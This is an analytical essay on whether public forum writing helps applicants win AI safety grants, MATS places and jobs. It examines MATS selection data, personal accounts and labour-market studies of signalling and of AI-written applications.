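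Counting activities is a crude measure, because one serious research project scores lower than three short introductory activities, so this result is weak evidence against forum writing. A long list of posts could be just as uninformative, though one excellent post might still matter. The analysis suggests replacing the question with one about what applicants have built, published or contributed.

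A question that asked applicants to rank several AI risks was more useful. MATS scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. Streams ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8 per cent of those who scored in the bottom fifth (AUC 0.646). People who read and write on the forums may score higher because they know which risks the field worries about most, so forum activity could help applicants who never mention it. But the score may partly measure agreement with MATS rather than good judgement.

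*Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that references from AI safety organisations had a stronger association with being ranked by a stream than any other type. Streams ranked 19.6 per cent of the 250 applicants with such a reference and 7.2 per cent of the rest. They ranked 11.3 per cent of applicants with a reference from academic AI or machine learning and 7.1 per cent of those without one.

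This doesn't mean that adding a referee from an AI safety organisation would nearly triple an applicant's chances. People with such referees have often already worked in the field, and that work may have impressed the streams. The group without such referees also includes people who dropped out or failed before giving any references. Streams ranked only three of the 412 applicants with no classified referee. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, having a referee from an AI safety organisation had an AUC of only 0.568.

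Still, the difference fits the idea that posts can help by introducing their authors to people who later vouch for them. It suggests that an applicant might gain more from a post that leads to three months' work with an established researcher than from one that gets many upvotes. The analysis has no data on how applicants met their referees, so it cannot show how often this happens.

In a voluntary survey of 123 MATS alumni, summarised in *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, respondents most often said the programme had given them connections and strengthened their CVs, rather than directly developed their skills. Successful and enthusiastic alumni were probably more likely to answer.

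### What predicted doing well

Being chosen is a different outcome from doing good research. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The analysis used applications to predict the average of these ratings and reported the results as R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for. In symbols,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average rating).

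If the predictions are perfect, R² is 1. If they do no better than guessing the average rating for everyone, it is 0.

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features explained 8 per cent of the variation in mentor-evaluation scores in cohort 7, 34 per cent in cohort 8 and 26 per cent in cohort 9. The accompanying text puts the figure below 25 per cent, but that is true only of cohort 7. Even an R² of 34 per cent reduces the typical prediction error by only about a fifth, compared with predicting the average score for everyone.

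These figures are also too optimistic, because the analysis tested its predictions on the same few people it had used to fit them. The three regressions covered 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The description suggests five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for the others. Five columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about 9 per cent of the variation among 57 people, slightly more than the real application features did. The standard correction for the number of predictors reduces the three figures to roughly 0, 23 and 12 per cent.

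Mentor ratings are an imperfect measure of research ability. Mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all four, so the ratings may mostly reflect a general impression. Average ratings also barely changed as competition grew. Better predictors may be hard to find because of limits in the ratings as well as in the applications.

The most direct hint that earlier public work might matter comes from a score for applicants' publication records. In cohorts 8 and 9, central reviewers also scored research independence, technical execution and motivation. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that the publication score contributed more than any other feature to predicting whether fellows in these cohorts later published. The AUCs for all features together were 0.777 and 0.753.

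However, the cohort 8 result is based on 21 people, 10 of whom had published. Thirteen of the 87 people in cohort 9 had published, partly because they had had only about six months to do so. With so few cases, several predictors can seem to work well by chance. According to the analysis, its AUCs are optimistic because the predictions were not tested on new people.

The analysis also never defines "publication record". Reviewers may have considered only academic papers, or may have included blog posts and technical reports. The narrower meaning is a little more likely, because MATS lists publications and blog posts separately in its advice to applicants. On that reading, the result shows mainly that people who had published papers were more likely to publish papers again, since the outcome was a count of papers and citations. It would be little help in judging someone whose only public work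 is on LessWrong.

References from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than performance. In *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows in cohort 9 with such a referee had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. Knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not measurably improve predictions based on the central reviewers' scores. The reviewers may have already noticed the same strengths, or the referee's employer may matter much less than what the referee wrote, which this comparison did not cover.

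### The problem of studying only people who got in

MATS can compare later performance only among the applicants it admitted, which tends to make a selection criterion look less useful than it is. Suppose 25 applicants are scored from 1 to 5 on coding skill and research judgement, with one applicant for each possible combination, so the two scores are unrelated. The programme admits everyone whose scores add up to at least 8, and later performance equals the coding score plus twice the judgement score.

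| Coding score | Average performance if everyone took part | Average performance of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Nobody admitted |
| 2 | 8 | Nobody admitted |
| 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 |

Better coders would perform better among all 25 applicants, but coding seems not to matter at all among the six whom the programme admits. The selection hides the value of coding skill because weaker coders need better judgement to get in. The one person admitted with a coding score of 3 has a perfect score for judgement, while people with a 5 for coding can get in with a 3 for judgement.

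*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that scores on a commercial coding test predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78, but their correlations with later mentor ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The analysis calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be right, since there is no sign that small differences in coding scores matter among fellows. But these data don't show that people with very low scores would have done just as well. In winter 2023–24, 40 per cent of those accepted had a perfect score, compared with 15 per cent of applicants. This left little variation to study among fellows, which may explain the paradox.

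*Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* has a similar problem. It compares the second-stage score with results on a five-hour research engineering test, which Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose among applicants to the stream they jointly ran. The correlation was 0.05, but only 87 people completed the test, and all of them had already passed several cuts. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.26, so a modest relationship is still possible even within this group.

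Analysing the whole applicant pool can instead overstate how well a score predicts success. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the second-stage score had an AUC of 0.823 among all empirical applicants but 0.678 among those who reached the streams. The first figure is inflated because most low-scoring applicants never reached a stream that could have ranked them. The second better reflects the streams' judgement but leaves out most of the weak applicants, so neither figure cleanly measures how well the score identifies good researchers.

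A better test would advance some applicants despite low scores and see how they did. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes something close to this. The organisers advanced 14 applicants because of strong coding scores, and streams ranked five of them, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the usual way. The organisers added another 118 people despite low scores, and streams ranked 11 per cent of them. The cut was therefore excluding some people whom mentors would have wanted, although the numbers are small and being ranked is not the same as doing good research.

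The same reasoning applies to forum writing. If MATS found that fellows with and without LessWrong posts received equal ratings, it could not conclude that posts carry no information about applicants. Those without posts might have got in because of better test results, papers or references. An employer who notices that several of its best researchers never posted is looking at a similarly selected group.

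In a much smaller study, the effective altruism group at the London School of Economics scored applicants to an introductory discussion fellowship on a questionnaire and CV, then on a group discussion resembling the programme. The discussion scores predicted how well participants later did. Most of the scores from the written application did not, though prior understanding of effective altruism was somewhat predictive. The total score explained about 35 per cent of the variation in overall performance. Fitting each component separately raised this to 69 per cent, but the small sample makes the higher figure unreliable. The group rejected about 60 per cent of applicants, so it too could follow only the people it had chosen. The result supports assessing applicants on samples of the work itself, and a forum post is such a sample only if the job involves similar research or argument.

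In summer 2026, MATS collected writing samples that would allow a more relevant test of whether people with better writing were more likely to get in or did better research afterwards. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* does not report either result, but it does report how often Pangram flagged text as AI-generated. At least 378 applicants supplied a sample long enough for Pangram to check. It flagged 7 per cent of first samples and 12 per cent of second ones, compared with 33 to 51 per cent of answers to the main questions on each track. Applicants may have written many of the samples earlier, for other readers. Pangram can be wrong, but the gap is large enough to suggest that existing writing was more often the applicant's own.

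## Accounts by applicants, grantees and hires

Unlike selection statistics, first-person accounts can show one person's path from a first post to a grant or a job. They are most useful for establishing the order of events, because a post can only have influenced a decision that came after it.

### Two routes to a first grant

John Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018. By then he had written a fair amount on LessWrong and done some research on agency in his spare time. He tried several things over the next year before settling on alignment research, and the LTFF gave him his first grant in late 2019. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he guesses that someone with the same background who knew what they wanted from the start would need only a few months. He never went to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like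 a doctoral programme.

Wentworth was posting before he had any funding, and his posts dealt with the kind of problem the grant paid him to study. At least one commenter on the LTFF's 2019 grants already wanted to fund him because of those posts. His case fits the idea that selectors read posts as samples of work. But he doesn't say which posts the fund managers had read, or whether he knew any of the managers when he applied.

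A physicist who replied to Wentworth's post took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019, alongside a full-time job and children. At first he hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He then blogged about some original ideas that turned out to be bad, and about different ones for roughly a year. He didn't want to move to another city for a job, so around June 2020 he started looking for money to do research full-time. The LTFF rejected his application.

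The commenter is almost certainly Steven Byrnes, a physicist in Boston who had been fitting his research in between work and children. Wentworth calls the commenter Steve, and Byrnes later announced a grant to spend a year on AI safety. He thanked Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner of a draw decides where it goes. Byrnes says on his website that he has worked full-time on safety research since March 2021, at first on grants and now at Astera.

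The new grant seems to have come about through the failed application. The LTFF had rejected it although he had posted regularly for about a year. It told him exactly what he would need to reapply, but he found this hard to do in his spare time. People forwarded the rejected application, rather than a post, to one another, and a few months later he received an offer from a different source.

His posts may still have helped. One reader commented on his announcement that they occasionally plotted how to help people, particularly Byrnes, do this work full-time. Byrnes had introduced himself in the announcement as someone readers might know from his posts and comments, so his writing had probably won him that supporter. This fits the idea that posts introduce their authors to people who later vouch for them. But Byrnes doesn't say whether Barnes had read his posts. As with Alex Turner's first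 grant, it is hard to separate the effect of the writing from that of other people's opinion of the writer.

Byrnes eventually got funding despite the bad early ideas. Asya Bergal had warned that weak earlier research could count against an applicant, but a writer who keeps writing and improves can apparently recover.

### Posts that led to a conversation with an employer

In *My thoughts on direct work and joining LessWrong*, Robert describes getting a job through a post whose content hardly mattered. He was a software engineer in Los Angeles who had read LessWrong since about 2011 and had sought an internship at MIRI after graduating, which he says he spent mostly improving a program for mailing out books. In February 2022 he posted a question asking which alignment organisations were hiring remote workers. The answers included some he hadn't heard of, but he didn't apply to any of them.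 He had also found a bug in the website while writing the question, and reporting it led to a short conversation with Ruby, who worked on LessWrong, about remote work and how Lightcone Infrastructure hired people.

In April he began to consider leaving Los Angeles and asked Ruby about the interview process. He had more calls, visited the office to talk to Habryka, went through technical screening and flew to Berkeley in May for a work trial. He started the job on 5 July.

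The post got Robert an introduction only by accident. Lightcone still tested him, and he doesn't mention anyone there judging his writing. A bug report also shows the people who run a website something close to the work they need done. Someone applying to a policy institute is unlikely to get an introduction this way.

Robert and Marius Hobbhahn both give the applicant's side. Hobbhahn's blog posts brought him several invitations to apply for jobs or help with projects. Employers rarely publish their side, but MIRI (2014) did when it announced several new team members on 13 March of that year. They included Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, its first full-time hires for a team working on "Friendly AI", an older name for AI that reliably benefits people.

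MIRI credited Soares with working through much of its reading list in time for a December 2013 workshop, where he showed he could contribute in several ways, including writing. Fallenstein had attended four earlier workshops and contributed to several new results. MIRI did not mention forum posts by either of them.

Soares gives the same sequence of events in *Taking the reins at MIRI*. He was working at Google when he attended the workshop, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. MIRI's stated reasons were his studying and what its researchers saw him do at the workshop, though his posts may have helped him get there. When he took over as MIRI's head in 2015, he told LessWrong readers that many of them already knew him in person or through his blog posts. Someone who knew only about the popular posts and the job might conclude that the posts had led to the job.

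### People selected on other evidence

Jay, a software engineer, received an LTFF grant in 2022 to retrain for alignment work. He had a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th and three and a half years in industry, including a year and a half at Amazon. He had also done half of an online machine-learning course. His application centred on a study plan, which he later thought was more detailed than necessary. He proposed three budgets, at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of his salary as a contractor. The fund agreed to 75 per cent and added money for tutoring and computing.

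Jay does not mention forum posts as part of his case. He sought advice on his plan from AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, and from people at laboratories where he hoped to work. Such conversations can lead to introductions without any public writing. Five months into the grant, he won a place at MATS. He thinks his switch to studying transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, helped a lot. His fellow participants included at least three doctoral students from leading universities.

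One unusually successful applicant to MATS's summer 2024 round was offered interviews by 12 mentors and places by five, but chose a different opportunity. The applicant had answered written questions from 13 mentors, only three of whom offered an interview. The other nine interview offers came from mentors who had not received such answers, so something else in the application must have interested them.

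In the interviews, mentors were most interested in two projects on the applicant's CV: a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from language models, and a study of how well models can act without human help, done at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They asked much less about the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on deception by AI. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests counted for much more than other experience. A forum post reporting a good experiment might have had a similar effect, but a purely conceptual essay probably would not.

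The second MATS applicant won a place in autumn 2026, in a stream run by OpenAI's safety team, with no machine-learning experience on an otherwise strong CV. It listed a paper on automated planning, two mathematics papers (one with a well-known researcher), and an internship at a large technology company. The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which was apparently low. Answering 14 questions for nine streams took 20 to 25 hours, and the answers came to about 4,500 words.

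Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant. The OpenAI stream gave a 25-minute interview, and the applicant had the impression that a written answer was the main reason for it. The interviewer also brought up the answer. The selector seems to have treated it as a work sample, but the applicant had written it privately for that stream, so karma and promotion could not have played a part.

The applicant had earlier failed to get into either the Astra Fellowship or OpenAI's safety fellowship. People who are good enough for one programme can fail to get into a similar one, so a single success or failure is weak evidence about the value of anything on a CV.

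### When writing in public is a burden

In 2023 a software engineer explained on LessWrong why they were not yet working on alignment full-time. As they understood it, the usual advice to newcomers was to write up their ideas, discuss other people's work and keep going until it was enough, but they could only assume that it eventually would be. They were tired after a full day's work, and clear writing took a lot of effort. They also thought some of their skills, such as coming up with ideas, were hard to demonstrate.

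The engineer also feared that the ideas most likely to impress a funder might be too dangerous to publish, because an idea that helps researchers understand AI systems may also help companies build more powerful ones. A commenter replied that unpublished research quickly loses its value, so researchers should usually publish ideas that could help with alignment. The engineer's problem probably affects few applicants, but those who have it cannot solve it by writing more. They could show the work privately to a selector if they already know one.

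The engineer had not applied to the LTFF and was about to start the online part of Wentworth's MATS stream. A guest manager at the LTFF replied to the post, which was about the difficulty of showing ability to funders. The manager said that the fund was often keen to pay people to try alignment research for about six months, usually at 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry. The engineer had not been sure that such grants still existed. The manager encouraged them to apply but promised nothing, and another commenter warned that money had been tight since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to the field.

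The advice to write may be even less useful for people outside research. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of trying to move into the field as a freelance web designer. As a volunteer, she redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website. She also took a course, went to a conference and subscribed to newsletters. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no contract. People had repeatedly told her to write publicly to show commitment and clear thinking, but she doubted this was a good use of most people's time.

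Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied that he shared her doubts. He thought applicants should instead show clear success at the kind of work they want to do, and that for most jobs doing so doesn't require writing. But he added that success in some general roles is hard to demonstrate. For instance, an article about recruiting might be one of the better ways for a recruiter to show skill, even though recruiters don't write much. Marais agreed that writing was not bad advice for many people.

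West's reply is valuable because he selects applicants himself. He treats writing as a work sample, which counts only if it reveals something about how well the applicant would do the job. By that standard, the events page Marais redesigned should help her more than an essay on AI risk would.

Personal contacts may still matter for such jobs. West was unsure how to word a job advertisement so that highly skilled generalists would recognise themselves in it. He had considered asking people he knew well for referrals, which he thought was a good solution but meant not hiring from outside his circle. A generalist who decides not to write therefore still needs some way to meet the people West might ask. Volunteering could be one, though it can take more time than writing a post.

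Other readers of Marais's account disagreed about what public writing shows. One thought a long history in AI safety circles, including on LessWrong, suggested that a person believed in the cause and would not leave for a better-paid job. If employers agree, a record of posting could count as evidence of commitment, whatever the quality of the posts. Another reader, with more than 20 years' experience in communications, considered public signalling necessary but not sufficient, even for someone who led communications work.

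A third reader worried that expecting volunteer work, networking and public writing favoured people who could afford a long period of uncertainty. One of her mentors was leaving the field because she needed an income. In the 2023 discussion, a parent of two had made a similar point about grants lasting only 6 to 12 months. Byrnes avoided some of this risk by keeping his job until he had funding, but pointed out that some jobs leave no time or energy for a side project.

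### Why success stories are easy to find

Jay wrote his account after at least three people asked him about his grant within six months. People who have just been turned down are asked less often, and may not want to discuss the rejection where future employers can see it. Marais is an exception, but she was still looking for work and hoped to meet others who wanted to fix the same problems.

The applicants' accounts also appeared on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. Someone who got a job through a professor and dislikes online discussion is unlikely to describe it there. This can make posting seem more helpful than it is. Suppose 200 people apply for grants, half of them regular forum writers, and posting has no effect on their chances, so one in five people in each group succeeds. Suppose also that successful people publish accounts more often than unsuccessful ones, and forum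 writers more often than others. Successful forum writers would then be overrepresented in the published accounts.

| | People | Share who publish an account | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum writers who succeed | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Forum writers who fail | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Others who succeed | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Others who fail | 80 | 2.5% | 2 |

Twelve of the 22 accounts describe a success, although only a fifth of applicants succeeded. Forum writers wrote 10 of those 12, but posting did not help them. To learn whether posting worked, a reader would also need to hear from the 178 people who published no account.

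This bias makes the accounts by Jay and the two MATS applicants more persuasive than some of the others. One would expect people who write on a forum to give it too much credit, but these three credit a study plan, research projects and a private essay. They may have left out earlier posts that helped them, but they had little obvious reason to. Their accounts also show that a reader who finds a MATS fellow's popular post could easily assume it helped the fellow get in, even if the fellow wrote it afterwards.

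Career motives may also affect what people write. One April Fools' post on the EA Forum recommended the site as a better LinkedIn, where applicants could become known to employers by posting regularly. The joke depends on readers recognising career-minded posting, and some selectors presumably recognise it too.

Even candid authors rarely know why a selector chose them. Jay says he learned only "one bit of information - the acceptance", and could not tell whether he had been an obvious choice or a borderline case. Soares misjudged his standing with MIRI. When it made him a research associate, a role he could combine with his job at Google, he told a LessWrong reader that he should not be near the front of the queue for a full-time position, but MIRI hired him full-time soon afterwards. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, Hobbhahn partly inferred the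 reasons for his rejections from his sense that the interviews had gone badly.

Wentworth's advice has a similar gap. One of the LessWrong users who later reviewed his post wanted to hear from someone who had started independent research by following it, or from grantmakers who had met such people. Even without such accounts, the reviewer thought the advice seemed about right, based on what they knew of the field.

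## Experiments and large studies of public work as a hiring signal

Applicants rarely learn whether a post changed a selector's mind. A researcher could test this by sending selectors pairs of applications that differ only in whether they link to a good post, or a programme like MATS could hide such links from a random half of its reviewers. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI safety hiring or grants. The closest studies are of other labour markets, and each covers only part of the question.

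### What a senior colleague's attention is worth

*Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Twitter experiment with 519 new economists looking for jobs in 2022–23. Each candidate wrote a tweet about their main paper, and the researchers posted all the tweets from one account with about 2,000 followers. They then picked 247 candidates at random and asked established economists in the same subfield to share those candidates' tweets with a comment. Because the selection was random, the papers in the two groups should have been equally good on average.

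Tweets in the control group got 899 views on average, and sharing added almost 4,000. Of the 519 candidates, 417 later reported how their job search had gone. Those in the control group had received an average of 5.4 invitations to visit an employer and give a talk, a late stage of hiring in economics. Candidates whose tweets were shared received about one more (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 2.04). They also received about 3.4 job offers, compared with 3 in the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Sharing had no clear effect on first interviews, perhaps because many employers had sent interview invitations before it began.

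Even the extra visit is uncertain. The promoted candidates were slightly more likely to answer the final survey, and when Qiu and colleagues allowed for possible distortion from this, the range of plausible effects included zero. In both groups, 92 per cent of respondents had found a job. The sharing may have given candidates more choice, but there is no sign that it helped people who would otherwise have been unemployed to find work.

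Candidates whose tweets went to highly cited economists for sharing received 2.1 more visits than those whose tweets went to less cited ones. On some measures, candidates did better when the economist had fewer followers. Enthusiastic wording made little difference. These comparisons involve smaller groups, so they are less reliable than the main result. *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, a commentary on the experiment, suggests a possible explanation. Recruiters have hundreds of applications to get through in a short time, and they can take a shared tweet as a sign that a candidate's research is close to that of a professor they know.

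The nearest equivalent on the forums is a respected researcher who promotes a post, links to it or discusses it in the comments. The experiment suggests that one such reader could help an author more than many upvotes from people the selector has never heard of. It doesn't show that posting helps, because the control group posted too. All the candidates had a finished research paper, and most had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers who were already recruiting. Someone with no doctorate who applies to two fellowships is in a very different position, and those fellowships will probably set tests that economics departments don't.

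### Writing for reputation

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions and earn public reputation points. *What Makes Geeks Tick?* (Xu, Nian and Cabral, 2020) compared users' activity on the site before and after they found a new job. Activity that could earn reputation fell by 23.7 per cent, compared with only 7.4 per cent for activity that could not.

A new job leaves people with less spare time, which should reduce both kinds of activity. If it reduces them equally, lost time does not explain the remaining gap of about 16 percentage points. Xu and colleagues argue that the gap arose because users had been building a reputation partly to get hired. They tested some other explanations, such as a mismatch between users' skills and the site's questions, and found evidence against them. Employers did not hire at random, though, so the case for a career motive depends on how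 comparable the two kinds of activity are. In another study of the site, Zaggl found that users with stronger career concerns contributed more, especially when there were more vacancies and expected salaries were higher.

These studies show what programmers believed about employers, but not that employers looked at anyone's reputation or that the people they hired would have done worse without it. Programmers could all be mistaken about how employers use reputation, just as AI safety applicants could be mistaken about how employers and funders use LessWrong posts.

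One reader of Marais's account treated a long posting history as proof of commitment to the cause. Selectors have less reason to do that if people also write on LessWrong to get hired. But a post written for career reasons can still be evidence of ability, just as an employer can still learn something from a degree taken for career reasons if weak students find it hard to get. A similar drop in posting after people join AI safety organisations would be harder to interpret, because some employers restrict what their staff can publish.

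### What happened when applications became cheap to write

In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs, gave its paying members a tool that wrote their applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 small coding jobs on the site between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consisted of a price and a short written proposal.

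A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on how well a proposal was tailored to the job, for instance whether its author had understood the task. The rest was for general qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

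| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among those hired | 1.7 percentage points | About zero |

Before ChatGPT, the same worker typically scored about 0.4 points higher on a proposal that took twice as long to write. Workers who took longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long anyone had taken, but they could get some idea from how tailored the proposal was. With the site's AI tool, taking twice as long went with a score about 0.2 points lower. Proposals still varied a great deal in quality, but employers could no longer use that variation to tell who had made an effort.

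Effort still predicted results after ChatGPT, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. Among hired workers with similar prices, reputations and proposals, those who took twice as long had a 3.5-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star result before ChatGPT and a 3.2-point higher chance afterwards.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and removed the written signal completely. Employers in the model hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not make up for the loss by charging less. These figures depend on the model's estimates of ability, which nobody measured directly, and on the assumption that the text had become worthless. The comparison in the table has a different weakness, because other things changed over the same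 period. For example, applications per job more than doubled.

A second study of the same site, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), also concludes that the writing tool made cover letters less informative. It covers only six months of the tool's use, and it warns that the damage could be worse in markets where employers have fewer other signals. AI safety selectors are relatively well placed here, since many can set tests and call referees.

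This may not carry over to forum posts, for two reasons. First, the average proposal took about a minute and a half to write, while a serious post can take weeks. Second, employers on the site seem to have valued tailoring much more than polish. Before ChatGPT, they would pay more for workers whose proposals scored well on the tailored criteria, but showed no clear preference for those who scored well on the general ones. A forum post is written for everyone, so it can't show that its author has thought about a particular job. Its value to an employer has to come from something else, such as the research it contains.

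### Why some posts may lose less than others

Galdin and Silbert base their model on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 argument that a signal works when less able people would lose more than they gain by copying it. Suppose that a place on a shortlist is worth 50 hours of work to any applicant, and that selectors shortlist anyone with a good post. The hours in this table are invented.

| Type of post | Hours for a strong researcher | Hours for a weak researcher | Who writes it |
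|---|---|---|---|
| Essay written without help | 20 | 100 | Strong researchers |
| Essay written with a language model | 4 | 8 | Both |
| Original experiment, with a model writing the text | 30 | 80 | Strong researchers |
| Original experiment, with a model doing most of the research too | 10 | 20 | Both |

In the first row, a weak researcher would have to spend 100 hours on an essay to gain something worth 50 hours to them, so they don't write one. The selector can therefore trust the essay. With a language model, the weak researcher needs only 8 hours and now writes one as well. This is still twice as long as the strong researcher needs, but the difference no longer matters because both times are far below 50 hours. The selector learns nothing from an essay and soon stops giving essays much weight. This hurts strong researchers who have no other way to show what they can do.

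In the third row, an experiment keeps more of its value as evidence than an essay does, because writing was only a small part of the work. The author still had to choose a question, get the code to run and work out whether a surprising result was a discovery or a bug. This advantage disappears in the fourth row. Language models already do a large share of the work in some research on LessWrong, and the site's rules on machine-written text do not forbid this. A post with original results is therefore safer evidence than an essay for now, but that may soon change. Selectors can partly protect themselves by looking at the code and asking about failed attempts.

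A long public exchange also shows how an author answers questions that other people chose. The replies are dated, and those people can later tell a selector whether the author understood their objections. An applicant could paste every objection into a language model, but would have to keep doing so undetected for months, long before knowing which selector might read the thread. Exchanges from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are largely free of this suspicion. None of the studies tested experiments or comment threads, so all this is inferred from the finding that effort on Freelancer.com continued to predict good work.

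### Rules and labels for machine-written text

Before LessWrong introduced marked blocks for machine-written text in 2026, its established users could publish such text if they had added significant value, met a high standard and could vouch for everything in it. An essay pasted straight from a language model would usually fail. LessWrong bars first-time writers from using machine-written text, and its moderators read posts and run automated detectors on them.

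An unmarked forum post by a newcomer is now somewhat better evidence of the newcomer's own writing than a post on a personal blog. It isn't proof, because people can break the rules, detectors make mistakes, and readers don't always notice machine-written text. In discussions of the policy, one person reported seeing clearly machine-written posts reach about 20 karma.

A label doesn't mean the research is bad. One author complained that the rules would have forced them to label several popular posts they had edited, some heavily. They said they would probably have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

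*Labor market signals* (2026) provides some evidence on how selectors respond to such information, from two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more. If AI safety selectors react the same way, reliable labels could make good unaided writing more valuable.

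MATS generally bans machine-written applications, but Neel Nanda encouraged applicants to use language models in his research task. These policies conflict less than they seem to, because using language models is part of the research he was testing, while an essay about an applicant's own motives is of little use if a machine wrote it.

### Which evidence predicts good work

Even if a post honestly shows its author's ability to write and reason, it may not predict how well they would do the job. Psychologists measure how well a test predicts job performance by giving it to candidates or employees and correlating their scores with their performance. A correlation of 0 means the test predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-examined decades of such research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*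 and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how well most hiring methods predict performance.

The exaggeration came from correcting for a problem that also affects MATS's data, where researchers can follow only the people who got in. Psychologists had raised their estimates to allow for the missing weak candidates, by about 40 per cent for interviews. But about 80 per cent of the studies tested existing employees, whose employers had hired them on other grounds. If a company hired its staff by interview and a psychologist later gave them a coding test, the interviews would have kept out some weak coders, but usually not enough to narrow the range of test scores by more than 10 per cent. A large correction makes little sense in such a case.

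The table gives the estimates from a later paper by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people does the job better. This assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | Correlation with performance | Chance of picking the better of two people |
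|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work-sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.23 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

The estimate for work samples comes from 54 studies, all but one on existing employees. The average correlation in the raw data was 0.26. Supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of performance, which makes any test look worse than it is, so Sackett and colleagues divided the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability (0.26 ÷ √0.60 ≈ 0.34). A smaller correction for studies with objective measures of performance brought the figure to 0.33. Some psychologists think Sackett and colleagues went too far in leaving out the correction for missing candidates. The dispute makes little difference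 for work samples, since one plausible version of that correction raises the estimate only to 0.36.

Forum posts lack the common task and scoring of a work-sample test, so the 0.33 figure does not measure their predictive value. These studies also covered ordinary jobs, and supervisors' ratings may be a poor guide to who will have the rare important idea in research.

Hiring methods that sample the work itself tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits, and years of experience in a job predict almost nothing. By analogy, an interpretability team should pay attention to a good interpretability experiment and largely ignore how long its author has been on LessWrong. The team could learn still more by asking every interviewee the same questions about a piece of their own research, such as why they chose the method and what they would now do differently. Applicants could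 discuss either a suitable post or an unpublished report.

There is no good estimate of how well a referee's opinion predicts performance. Sackett and colleagues left reference checks out of their new estimates because there was too little information, and the older figure of 0.26 predates their criticism. This gap is serious because a post may help its author most by leading to a reference.

No method in the table is accurate enough to rely on alone. When Sackett and colleagues looked at five common predictors separately and in every possible combination, the average correlation was 0.47, higher than for any single method in the table. A post that predicted performance only weakly could therefore still improve a decision if it showed something the interview and the work test had missed.
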